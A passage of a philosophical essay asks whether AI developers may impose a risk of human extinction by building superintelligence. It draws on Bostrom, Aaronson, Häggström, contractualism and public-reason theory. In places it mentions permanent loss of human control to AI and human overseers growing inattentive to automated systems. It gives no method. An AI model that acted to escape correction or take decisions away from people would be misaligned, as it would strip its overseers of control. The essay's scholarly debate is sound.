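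Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He opens an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a note that an overall judgement would have to include important factors that he leaves out.

### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a far lower limit than Bostrom. In *Should GPT exist?*, written in February 2023 while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

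Many readers took this for his estimate of the danger. The following month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that the two numbers were separate, though he also estimated about a 2% chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction. He thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured proceeding "with extreme caution". In a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he admitted that they had foreseen more than he had and that he should revise his views.

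Häggström's objection that risks accumulate applies to a company that used such a number as its limit for each release. After 35 releases that each carried a 2% risk, the chance of survival would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. To keep the total risk from those releases to 2%, the company would have to limit each one to about 0.06%. It would also have to persuade its rivals to share that 2% limit, since their releases add to the same total.

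A defender could reply that the releases are not independent. If a model proves harmless, a slightly more capable one built in the same way is probably less dangerous than people had feared, so the risks should not simply be multiplied together. This reply works better for small improvements than for a model that can do something new, such as designing its own successor. The objection doesn't affect Aaronson's definition, because he set a limit for the whole bargain, not for each release.

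### Who would gain

Jones and Bostrom both find that the worst-off have the most to gain from taking the risk. In Jones's model, an extra dollar matters more to poor people, so they should accept more danger in exchange for growth. When γ is 2, an American on average consumption should refuse an AI with a 2% annual risk, while someone on half that amount should want to switch it on. Bostrom expects people who are old, ill or poor to prefer an earlier launch. If AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, a child with 70 years left should accept a risk of up to 22%, and a grandparent with ten years left should accept up to 67%. Giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice do, would usually strengthen the argument for launching sooner.

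This is a serious reply to the objection that the gamble appeals only to the rich, but it assumes that the poor would receive the benefits. Jones assumes the same growth for everyone, and in Bostrom's model everyone's death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. Yet Bostrom also says that medicines developed by systems just short of AGI would have to pass clinical trials and would then take time to spread around the world. Rejuvenation treatments might face similar delays, although a superintelligence could perhaps shorten them.

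A rise in average life expectancy can hide how unevenly the benefits are shared. If only one person in ten received the treatment, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and launching would still raise the average at any risk up to 77%. The other nine would face the same chance of death and gain no extra years. Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries and people would benefit most, but a farmer in Malawi would need to know that before agreeing that the operation was worth the risk.

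### What people want besides a longer life

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström doubts that most people have the preferences built into the models. He imagines asking an ordinary person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to react with disbelief rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Even if these people misunderstand their own interests, developers would be risking their lives based on preferences those people do not have.

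Häggström is guessing rather than reporting a survey, and some of the evidence favours Bostrom. People might reject the gamble because they think a human life is complete after about 70 years, so that centuries more would add little. Bostrom suspects that people think this because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. So even very ill old people want to go on living. But that also gives them a reason to avoid a gamble that might kill them next year, and the study doesn't show what risk they would accept for a much longer life.

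People also care about each other. Bostrom grants that a grandmother may want to delay superintelligence for her grandchildren's sake, but replies that they may want to hurry it for hers, so these wishes might roughly cancel out. That seems plausible, but it doesn't cover the wish that one's language, religion or country should outlive everyone now living. Häggström objects that his own concern for people not yet born is also missing from Bostrom's calculation.

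### Future generations

Häggström was surprised that Bostrom counts only people now alive, because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Bostrom says he has left future people for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown its conclusion.

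Counting future people can make even a tiny risk look terrible. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström repeats the calculation with one of Bostrom's own earlier estimates, that ten million billion people could yet live on Earth, and gets an expected loss of ten billion lives. He does not rely on this argument, because multiplying a very small probability by a very large number can justify almost anything, and because he thinks the danger to people now alive is reason enough to stop.

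Jones shows that concern for future people can also favour taking the risk. If AI brings only wealth, the tolerable risk of extinction falls towards zero as future people count for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, all later generations live longer too, and in one version of his model a 90% risk becomes worth taking. This result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people who turned AI down today could develop similar medicine in 50 or 100 years, later generations would still live longer. Refusing would then mainly harm people who died in the meantime, whereas extinction would prevent all later generations from existing.

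Jones's and Bostrom's models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Yet only the first could leave no families, countries or future children. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two differently and that allowing for this could lower the risks worth taking.

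### Utilitarians at AI companies

Some people would also count the wellbeing of AI systems as a benefit. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion article in AI Frontiers, argues that this makes utilitarians at AI companies dangerous. It criticizes total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If AI systems can feel pleasure, and can get more of it than humans from the same resources, the theory implies that the world should go to them. A utilitarian developer might then accept a risk of human extinction to create a vast population of happy AI systems.

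The article cites a paper on sharing the world with digital minds, in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe a compromise that would give those minds 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. It also reports researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior.

The logical point is sound, and critics of utilitarianism made it long before AI. The evidence about the companies is weaker. Critch's figure is one researcher's estimate, and much of the other evidence is marriages, friendships and shared links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The article concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. It also proposes that the US government might block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies once AI can do more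 of the research, which would mean restricting people for their moral beliefs.

Jones and Bostrom count only human wellbeing, so their conclusions do not depend on the wellbeing of AI systems. Someone who rejects utilitarianism could still find the surgery comparison persuasive. But a developer who does count the wellbeing of AI systems should say so, since most of the people at risk would not regard a future without humans as a benefit to them.

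### Waiting for a safer method

Bostrom accepts that delay can be sensible, just as a heart patient who expects a better surgeon next year may sensibly postpone an operation. His timing models often favour some delay, but the slower safety research goes, the less there is to gain by waiting. In his basic model, if the risk is 20% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. A developer who had made almost no progress on safety could use this as a reason to hurry.

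Other routes to longer lives would weaken the argument for hurrying. Bostrom says that if specialised AI or ordinary medicine produced effective anti-ageing treatments, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence. For example, he says that if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, it might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time. Jones's model leaves out delay, and he notes that it may be best to wait until safety work can no longer reduce the risk.

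Pausing can also do harm. Houlden modelled a six-month pause that cut the annual risk by 5 or 10%, and in most cases the harm from postponing growth slightly outweighed the benefit. But the losses were around 0.4% of the future's value, while the largest gain was 3.27%. Bostrom adds that a pause could drive research underground, move it into the military or turn into a permanent ban. Aaronson cites the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, believing they were protecting the planet. He thinks they made the world burn more fossil fuel and helped cause the climate crisis.

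These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and they show that stopping is not automatically the safe choice, but not that launching early is safer. Most of the harms on Bostrom's list would leave people alive to correct them, though some, such as a global tyranny set up to enforce a ban, might last a very long time.

### Betting with other people's lives

Bostrom's comparison with surgery fails on the question of who decides, because a surgeon who is sure that an operation is worth the risk still needs the patient's consent. Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

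When people made an earlier version of this complaint, asking who gave OpenAI the right to release its language models, Aaronson asked in return who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electricity or the car. The comparison is fair for a chatbot. It is weaker for an AI system that its developers think has a 10% chance of killing everyone, because the inventors of the printing press did not think their invention carried such a risk.

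A stronger reply is that refusing to build superintelligence also affects people who have not agreed to it. A woman dying of cancer might gladly take the risk, and a ban would deny her what may be her only chance of a cure. Her claim gives everyone else a reason to take the benefits seriously, but it does not obviously entitle her, or a company acting for her, to endanger billions of healthy people, any more than urgently needing a transplant entitles a patient to have a surgeon risk a stranger's life.

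The models cannot settle this, partly because their results depend on people's attitudes to risk. In Jones's simple model, raising γ, which measures risk aversion, from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk of extinction from a third to 4%, and people differ in how much they would risk for wealth or a longer life. In another exchange, Häggström declined to offer a calculation about a world with superintelligence because he doubted that anyone could build a precise enough model. Even with such a model, a developer would have to choose one attitude to risk for eight billion people, including those who would not choose it themselves.

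## The view that the risk must be justifiable to each person

During the World Cup final, a technician at a television station falls against exposed wires and gets very painful electric shocks. A colleague could free him by switching off the transmitter, but millions of viewers would then miss ten minutes of the match. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon uses this example against theories that add up benefits across people. With enough viewers, their total annoyance might exceed one man's pain, yet the colleague should clearly switch off the transmitter.

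Scanlon's explanation is that no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as the technician's. According to his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. A developer who accepted this could not justify a risk by showing that it would raise average life expectancy, as Bostrom does with his model. The developer would need a reason that a farmer in Malawi could not reasonably reject.

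### Scanlon's test

To judge a principle, a contractualist compares the strongest objection any one person has to it with the strongest objection any one person has to each alternative. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies this test to the transmitter example. If the colleague follows the principle of helping as many people as possible, the technician can object that he will keep getting shocks. If the colleague follows a principle of preventing serious harm even when this slightly inconveniences many people, a viewer's strongest objection is that she will miss some football. The technician's objection is stronger, so he can reasonably reject the first principle, and no viewer can reasonably reject the second.

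People may object only on their own behalf, so a million viewers cannot pool their complaints. But they can object for reasons other than their health or wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives the example of a rule that assigns burdens by race. Someone could reject this rule because it fails to respect them, even if assigning burdens at random would burden them just as much. Someone who was not consulted about a risk might make a similar complaint.

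Scanlon's test depends on what people could reasonably reject, so it gives nobody a veto. A reasonable person withdraws an objection on seeing that every alternative would burden someone else more. A landowner who simply dislikes railways could not block one, so contractualism avoids the stalemates that Hansson feared from a requirement of individual consent. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot justify a risk by pointing out that most people have not complained.

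### Prospects and outcomes

A careful driver kills a pedestrian named Bob. Bob benefited from cars all his life, but he lost more by dying early than he gained from them. If he could look back, he would have a stronger objection to allowing driving than anyone could have to banning it, since nobody else would lose as much by going without a car. His objection is an ex post complaint, which is based on the harm a person ends up suffering. If such complaints decide whether an activity is allowed, contractualists have to forbid driving and almost every other useful activity that eventually kills someone.

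Before the accident, Bob had a tiny chance of being killed and a near certainty of benefiting from cars. An ex ante complaint is based on prospects like these, and on that basis Bob has no good objection to driving. The main defence of this approach is Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, which Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains and criticises. Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors give them all the same vaccine. They have three to choose from:

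- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children completely but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom the doctors can already identify by their genes.

Vaccine 2 will not itself kill anyone, but the doctors can expect about 1,000 children to die because it doesn't work for them. Someone who looks at outcomes will choose Vaccine 1, because dying is much worse than having a paralysed leg. Frick chooses Vaccine 2, and asks what the doctors should do if only one child, whom Rüger calls Ann, were ill. Suppose that a healthy life is worth 10 to her, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to her and Vaccine 2 an expected 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would give her Vaccine 2. The same is true of each of the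 other 999,999 children. Even if a child dies, the doctors can truthfully say that they did what was best for that child on the evidence they had.

Frick rejects Vaccine 3, although it leads to about as many deaths as Vaccine 2, because the doctors could not justify it to the 1,000 children they knew it would not protect. Scanlon at first favoured judging by outcomes but changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

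Some defenders of ex post complaints discount each complaint by how unlikely it is that anyone will suffer the harm. This makes a risk easier to justify when few people are exposed. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the example of a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant. The route would save many passengers a lot of time, and the islander would face a tiny chance of being killed by a falling plane. Discounting makes the islander's complaint small enough for the flights to go ahead. But it barely reduces the complaint against allowing driving, because in a country with millions of drivers somebody is practically certain to die.

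### What a reasonable person can demand

Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, thinks that people can reasonably accept a risk of some harms that they could not reasonably accept if someone inflicted them directly. The philosopher Frances Kamm compares two ambulance policies. A city might let ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. It might also forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian lying in the road whenever the delay would kill the five patients inside. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second, though both trade one pedestrian's life for five patients' lives. Lenman responds by considering both the complaints people could make beforehand and the complaint of the particular person about to be killed. Pedestrians can agree beforehand to fast ambulances, but nobody can expect a particular pedestrian to lie in the road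 and die for the patients.

It is hard to say exactly what makes a harm "direct". Lenman doubts that it is simply a matter of whether people intend the harm or merely foresee it, and Scanlon denies that intentions decide whether an act is permissible. So the fact that AI developers do not want to kill anyone doesn't settle whether they may take the risk.

People can also demand precautions. In a passage from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), reproduced in the online discussion *Risks and impositions*, Scanlon considers a principle that lets risky projects proceed if those in charge take enough care. Anyone seriously injured by such a project has an obvious objection to this principle, but those who benefit from the project may have a good objection to any stricter one. How much care is enough therefore depends on how much of a burden further precautions would place on other people. If a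 developer could halve the risk of catastrophe by testing for another month, those at risk could reasonably reject a principle that let it skip the extra testing. They would have a weaker objection to the same risk if the developer had already taken every precaution that did not impose a comparable burden on someone else.

### A million separate risks and one shared risk

Suppose that each of a million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of death, and that these risks are independent, like the risks of a rare reaction to a drug. The chance that at least one person dies is:

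1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Now suppose that the same million people live below a dam with a one-in-a-million chance of bursting and killing them all.

| | Drug (separate risks) | Dam (one shared risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected number of deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that somebody dies | 63% | 0.0001% |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 0.0001% |

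If only each person's own chance of dying matters, the drug and the dam are equally objectionable ex ante. Ex post, the drug looks far worse, because it will probably kill somebody, while the dam will almost certainly never kill anyone. After discounting for probability, the strongest complaint against the drug is about 630,000 times as strong as the strongest complaint against the dam. Yet many people would think the dam worse, or at least no better, because it could wipe out a whole community.

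Curran reaches a similar result with an example about AI. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay to save ten patients who will otherwise die. Or he can fund AI safety research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research would save 50 lives in expectation. If the 100 million risks were independent, Arthur could tell the ten patients that he was letting them die to save about 50 others. But the risk is shared, so the research will almost certainly save no one. Curran concludes that people who are sceptical about adding up different people's complaints should save the patients, whether they look at prospects or outcomes.

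This conclusion does little to justify what AI developers are doing. Arthur is deciding whether to reduce a tiny risk that already exists, while developers are creating a much larger one. Curran tests whether a complaint counts against a more serious one by asking whether someone could refuse to bear the smaller burden to spare another person the larger one. A man who sees a child choking across the road has to cross and help if there is a very small chance that a car will hit him, but not if he has a 10% chance of dying. Complaints about a risk as large as Hubinger's estimate therefore count, even against the complaints of people who will certainly die without help.

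The dispute between the two approaches also mostly disappears for the risk of extinction. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, each person has a 10% chance of dying and there is a 10% chance that somebody dies, so the discounted complaint is the same under both approaches.

Contractualists can partly explain why a shared disaster may be worse. A woman who dies from the drug can expect her children, her language and her life's work to outlast her, but a woman who dies when the dam bursts may lose all of them. This is a personal reason, so she can object to the dam on that ground. But the drug may leave a widow or an orphan, while a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to grieve, so some personal reasons favour the dam. A contractualist who judges by prospects can call the dam worse if people care more about what outlasts them than about bereavement. For one who judges by outcomes,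 the extra loss would have to make each death 630,000 times as bad. If everyone on Earth faced a 10% risk, each death would need to be only ten times as bad, because separate risks of that size would be certain to kill someone.

Another view, partial aggregation, lets some complaints add up. Many serious harms can together outweigh a somewhat worse one, but no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, extends this view to risk and argues, against the most popular ex ante and ex post views, that people should sometimes prevent a small risk to a large number of others. That would give Arthur a reason to fund the research, but it partly brings back the adding up of harms across people that Scanlon wanted to avoid.

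### The patient, the child and the farmer

Consider three people whom a launch of superintelligence would affect. A dying patient has one year left and would gain 30 more if the launch succeeded. A healthy child has 70 years left and would gain 20. The farmer in Malawi has 40 years left and would gain only one, because the new treatments would hardly reach the village. If the launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone at once, each person's expected gain in years is:

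0.9 × years added by success − 0.1 × years left without AI

The table uses these invented figures to compare three policies with never building superintelligence. Under the waiting policy, developers spend ten years reducing the risk to 2%, and the patient dies in the meantime.

| Policy | Patient | Child | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, little for the farmer | +26.9 | +11.0 | −3.1 |
| Launch now, 20 extra years for the farmer too | +26.9 | +11.0 | +14.0 |
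| Wait ten years, then launch with shared benefits | 0 | +18.4 | +19.0 |

The farmer is worse off under the first policy than if nobody built superintelligence. If those were the only options, the patient would still have the stronger complaint, with almost 27 years at stake to the farmer's three or so. But developers could also share the benefits. This would cost their investors money, and a smaller return is a much weaker complaint than a shorter life. The farmer can therefore reasonably reject a launch without sharing. Such a launch would also violate Hansson's rule of fair exchange.

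A defender of the developers might compare the farmer with Jeb, an Amish man in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article who lives under a flight path and wants nothing from modern life. Jeb gains nothing from aeroplanes, but he benefits from a general freedom to live as one chooses, and other people's use of that freedom will sometimes put him at slight risk. This is a good answer to Jeb but a poor one to the farmer, because people can have that freedom without letting companies take a 10% chance of killing everyone.

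Sharing does not remove the objection to haste, because the child would still gain 7.4 expected years by waiting and the farmer 5. But the patient would lose 26.9. On these figures, the patient has the strongest complaint, even if there were one such patient and a billion such children. The rule that puts the technician's complaint ahead of those of millions of viewers also puts the patient's ahead of those of everyone who would be safer waiting. Critics of AI companies who appeal to contractualism need to answer this argument.

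Contractualists have two reasonable answers. The first is that partial aggregation might let the children's complaints add up, because losing seven years of life is much more serious than missing ten minutes of football. The second is that endangering someone differs from failing to rescue them. Scanlon thinks that prospective patients could reject a principle letting doctors withhold treatment from one person to use his organs to save five others. The extra danger of an early launch falls on the child mainly for the patient's benefit, and she could object to being used this way even though she would gain from AI overall. Within limits, her objection would not depend on how many extra years the patient received. But contractualists disagree about how much weight the distinction between endangering and failing to rescue deserves, and the patient will point out that he dies either way. If specialised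 medical AI could save him, his objection to waiting would disappear.

If waiting could not make superintelligence safer, the argument for delay would be much weaker. With the risk still at 10% after ten years, the child and the farmer would each gain only one expected year by waiting. Neither could object to the launch itself on grounds of length of life if success really would add 20 years to their lives. If it added fewer than about eight years, the child would be worse off than without AI. She could still object that nobody with authority to speak for her had agreed to the risk, or that she cared more about her family and country surviving than about living to 90. A developer who relies on the claim that there is no safer route has to prove it, because the child's objection is strong if a safer route exists.

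### What the ex ante view may permit

Rüger thinks Frick's approach makes people's lives depend too much on what others happen to know. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of which are made of extra-heavy glass. A bystander must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfiguring injuries. On a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, the injuries reduce a person's life to 9.5. If everyone can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will save her, because death is far worse than disfigurement.

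If the boxes are instead opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Shooting at that box gives each of them an expected score of 9.62, and shooting at the others gives 9.52. On Frick's view, the bystander should now let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger finds it absurd that painting the glass could make this right.

The objection has less force for extinction than for smaller disasters, because in an extinction there is no unlucky minority to identify. But suppose an AI system was certain to kill one person in a thousand and give everyone else an extra year of life, and nobody could predict who would die. Someone with 40 years left would lose 0.04 expected years and gain almost one. If only each person's prospects matter, the developer could justify the system to everyone, although it would kill eight million people. Frick could reply that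 people accept vaccines and roads on similar grounds. He also expects those who impose risks to make reasonable efforts to find out who will be harmed, so a developer could not avoid complaints by refusing to investigate.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a related problem. If a risk was justifiable to Bob beforehand, it is hard to explain in the same terms why anyone owes his family compensation if it kills him. A developer who accepted Frick's view might claim to owe nothing to the victims of a disaster if the risk had been a good bet for each of them. Rüger recommends a revised ex post approach, but anyone who adopts it still has to explain why driving is allowed.

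### People not yet born

Contractualists can count the complaints of people who will exist later. If a power station will leak radiation in 200 years, the people living nearby then could reasonably object, even though nobody can consult them now. Extinction is different because the people it prevents from existing would never be there to object.

Rethink Priorities argues that even if possible people have a claim to exist, as some contractualists might say, the claim would be extremely weak, since any particular future person has only a minute chance of being born, and contractualists do not add claims together. If contractualism is true, it argues, charitable money should go to measures such as malaria nets before reducing extinction risk. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran also finds contractualism largely incompatible with longtermism. Neither conclusion helps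 a developer justify the risk to the eight billion people alive now, but someone who thinks the worst thing about extinction is the loss of all later generations will find contractualism inadequate.

A permanent loss of control to AI would leave people who could complain. Children born 100 years later might live under systems that nobody could correct or switch off. But Derek Parfit's non-identity problem applies to their complaint. A change as large as superintelligence would affect who met whom and when they had children, so most of those people would never have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, it is hard to say that launching superintelligence made them worse off. Some contractualists answer that the developers would still have shown them too little respect, whoever they turned out to be.

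Parfit proposed letting people object on behalf of others' wellbeing, including that of people who might never exist. Anyone alive could then object to extinction because of the generations it would prevent. But people could also appeal to the total good that a risky technology might do, so the developer could again tell the farmer that the benefits to others were large enough to justify the risk. Scanlon excludes such reasons from his test. He regards contractualism as an account of what people owe to each other, so extinction could still be wrong for reasons that are no particular person's complaint.

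## The view that a public decision must authorise the risk

People will go on disagreeing about whether the dying patient, the child or the farmer has the strongest complaint, but somebody has to decide on their behalf. In October 2026 Sam Altman said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. He was explaining how OpenAI's approach to strict safety guardrails differs from Anthropic's, so he may have had harms much smaller than extinction in mind. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replied that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice.

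Austin's objection would stand even if Altman were right about the trade-off. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the philosopher David Estlund coined the phrase "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that whoever knows best is entitled to be in charge. A dentist who is right about the harms of sugar is not entitled to remove it from her neighbours' cupboards. On this view, a developer needs collective consent as well as good reasons before it may endanger everyone. Collective consent is agreement given for a group by a fair procedure, and it binds members who disagree.

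### Rawls and Gaus on public reason

The American philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), began from the fact that free people never come to agree about religion and morality, however carefully they think. Catholics, Muslims and atheists nevertheless live under the same laws, and the state forces all of them to obey. Under Rawls's principle of legitimacy, as Rost summarises it, political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Rawls called citizens reasonable if they are willing to live with others on fair terms and accept that others may honestly disagree with them.

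Public reason is the requirement that power over people rest on reasons they can accept despite their different moral and religious views. A politician who wants to close shops on Sundays may argue that workers need a common day of rest, but she should not justify the law by God's command, because citizens of other faiths have no reason to accept that. Rawls applied the requirement to constitutional essentials and basic justice rather than to every vote on a park or a bypass, and a risk to everyone's life is surely basic enough for the requirement to apply.

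Gerald Gaus argued in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) that people do not need to share reasons for accepting a rule, so long as each has a sufficient reason of their own. A Quaker may support religious freedom because she thinks nobody can force true faith, and an atheist because he wants to be left alone. Both can accept the rule even though neither accepts the other's reason. Rawls also hoped that people would find support for just institutions within their own beliefs, but he wanted officials to be able to offer reasons that everyone shares.

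Gaus's test allows more kinds of reason than Rawls's but is harder to pass. Each person compares a proposed rule with having no rule on the matter, and the rule fails if anyone, reasoning competently from their own values, would prefer no rule. If several rules pass, society can settle on any of them, for instance by voting. The test is only slightly weaker than the veto that worried Hansson, the difference being that confused or spiteful refusals do not count.

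For AI, what has to be justified depends on what "no rule" means. If developers are free to build superintelligence until a rule forbids it, a ban has to be justified to everyone, including Altman, who might reasonably prefer no rule. But if nobody may endanger other people's lives until a rule permits it, building superintelligence is what has to be justified to everyone, including the farmer in Malawi. Gaus put the burden of justification on whoever interferes with other people's freedom. He was usually thinking of the state, but a farmer who faces a 10% chance of being killed by a company's product can fairly say that the company interfered first.

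### Whether the principle binds a company

Rawls wrote about states, which make laws, punish people who break them and are hard to leave. He allowed churches and universities to make decisions for their own reasons, because their members can leave. OpenAI looks more like a university than a state, since it can't tax or imprison anyone. A chemical factory can poison a town without governing it, and the town needs it to comply with pollution law.

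The argument for treating the developers' power as public goes as follows.

1. The state owes people a special justification because its power is nearly inescapable, reaches their most basic interests and falls on people who are entitled to an equal say.
2. A developer with a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering everyone has power of the same kind. Nobody can escape it, and nothing is more basic than survival.
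3. These features create the need for justification, whatever legal form the power-holder takes.
4. So power over everyone's survival is public power, whoever holds it.

Amodei accepts something close to the second step. In a CBS interview quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), he said he worried that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could.

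The third step is the weakest, because a developer does something dangerous but doesn't claim a right to be obeyed, as a state does. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, meet a similar problem when they ask who should choose the values that developers build into AI. They think the best argument for a democratic choice is that it prevents illegitimate coercion, but its defenders first have to show that an AI system's values can coerce its users. A risk of death doesn't coerce the farmer in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't make the farmer do anything. Maheshwari and Nyholm's idea of domination fits better, since a master can have unchecked power over people without ever giving them an order.

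Even if the third step fails, the comparison with a factory does not help the developers much. In a democracy, a public authority must decide whether the factory may operate, and it must give reasons that the townspeople can accept. A developer who says that public reason binds only governments therefore concedes that a government should make the decision.

### Three reasons for taking the risk

People of nearly every religion and of none want cures for disease, so curing disease is the kind of reason Rawls accepts. But Gaus requires a reason to be sufficient for each person, and this one might not be. A woman who values her family's survival more than her own long life could welcome the cures and still refuse a 10% risk of losing everyone. She could also ask why the cures need superintelligence when specialised medical AI might find many of them. Curing disease is therefore a much better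 reason for medical research than for building superintelligence.

The argument about China is narrower. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) say that American labs and officials argue against binding regulation mainly by warning that China will win. In September 2026 Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Americans of all faiths can accept national security as a reason, but a teacher in Chengdu faces the same risk of extinction and can't be expected to accept it so that her own country loses. A broader argument is that democracies should lead because autocracies would abuse superintelligence. It appeals to freedoms that she may value too, but to persuade her, its defenders would need to explain how an American lead would protect her freedom as well as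 theirs.

The hope of a greater future civilisation is the weakest justification for the risk. Most people want their descendants to flourish, but that alone does not make extinction worth risking. The gamble appeals only to someone who gives enormous weight to people who may never exist, or who thinks AI minds could be worthy successors to humanity. These are contested beliefs about what gives life value, much like religious ones. Suppose a church sincerely believed that a dangerous ritual would bring eternal happiness to trillions of souls but had a 10% chance of killing everyone alive. Nobody outside the church would have to accept its reason for the ritual, even if its arithmetic were correct.

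The same rule restricts the developers' opponents. A government could ban superintelligence to protect people's lives, a reason that believers and unbelievers share, but not on the ground that only God may create minds.

Steingrüber and Baum argue that a "justificatory gap" remains when people can't settle which values are correct. If a developer could prove that its vision of the future was right, it would be justified in acting on it. Since nobody can prove this, democrats propose to fill the gap with a political justification, in which the people affected have a say.

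### Permission to build AGI

Most public debate about AI concerns guardrails, such as safety tests and limits on dangerous uses. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal argue that the public should decide whether it wants AGI before anyone decides how to make it safe. They reason that AGI would transform everyone's life and that its arrival is not inevitable. Because the people in a democracy are sovereign and stand as equals, they conclude that a choice of that size belongs to the public, although a few people at a few companies are now making it.

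Lazar and Pascal argue that a board of directors cannot represent the societies whose future it would change, even at those AI companies whose unusual structures are supposed to put the public interest ahead of profit. They also distinguish democratic input from democratic control, because whoever asks for input decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

Anthropic's history illustrates the difference. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles Anthropic's AI model Claude should follow. Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a model trained on their principles was less biased than the standard one in some areas. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave), but a small internal team had written it with help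 from Claude and a few outside experts. The 1,000 Americans had no power to make Anthropic do anything, and nobody had asked them whether to build AGI.

Aaronson's comparison with the printing press also applies to Lazar and Pascal's argument, which would require a referendum on every important invention unless it had a limit. The obvious limit is to require a public decision only where there is a serious risk of catastrophe, and that risk is the strongest reason for requiring one about AGI. Lazar and Pascal rely more on a different danger. If AGI were better than people at governing, people would be tempted to hand over one task after another until they had given up democracy without choosing to. Human overseers also tend to stop paying attention to automated systems that usually work. So even if AGI were safe, authorising it might be the public's last real decision, because later voters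 could have nothing left to control.

Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as evidence that societies can refuse a technology. The example shows that technological progress can be stopped, but cloning was an easy case because a country that gave it up lost little money and no military advantage.

Häggström demands both convincing evidence that the risk is small and the agreement of a solid majority of humanity. Together these would amount to strong public authorisation. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, similarly calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". By 2026 more than 133,000 people had signed it, according to Rost.

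"Buy-in" is a vaguer word than "consent". The statement does not specify how much buy-in is enough, which public must be convinced, or who would judge whether it had been. A company could spend billions on advertising and then point to favourable opinion as buy-in. Häggström's requirement of a solid majority of humanity is clearer about who must agree, but someone would still need to organise the vote. Both proposals rightly require permission before building starts.

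### Amodei and "legitimate democratic processes"

In November 2026 this disagreement became a public argument about Anthropic. Axios reported that some of its employees thought humanity would eventually hand decision-making over to superintelligent AI, and in some circumstances should. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will to AI. He wrote that he had constantly argued in his essays that AI needs to be governed by "legitimate democratic processes". Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports that he called government by AI a "terrible idea". He distinguished this from automating particular tasks, such as driving or designing medicines.

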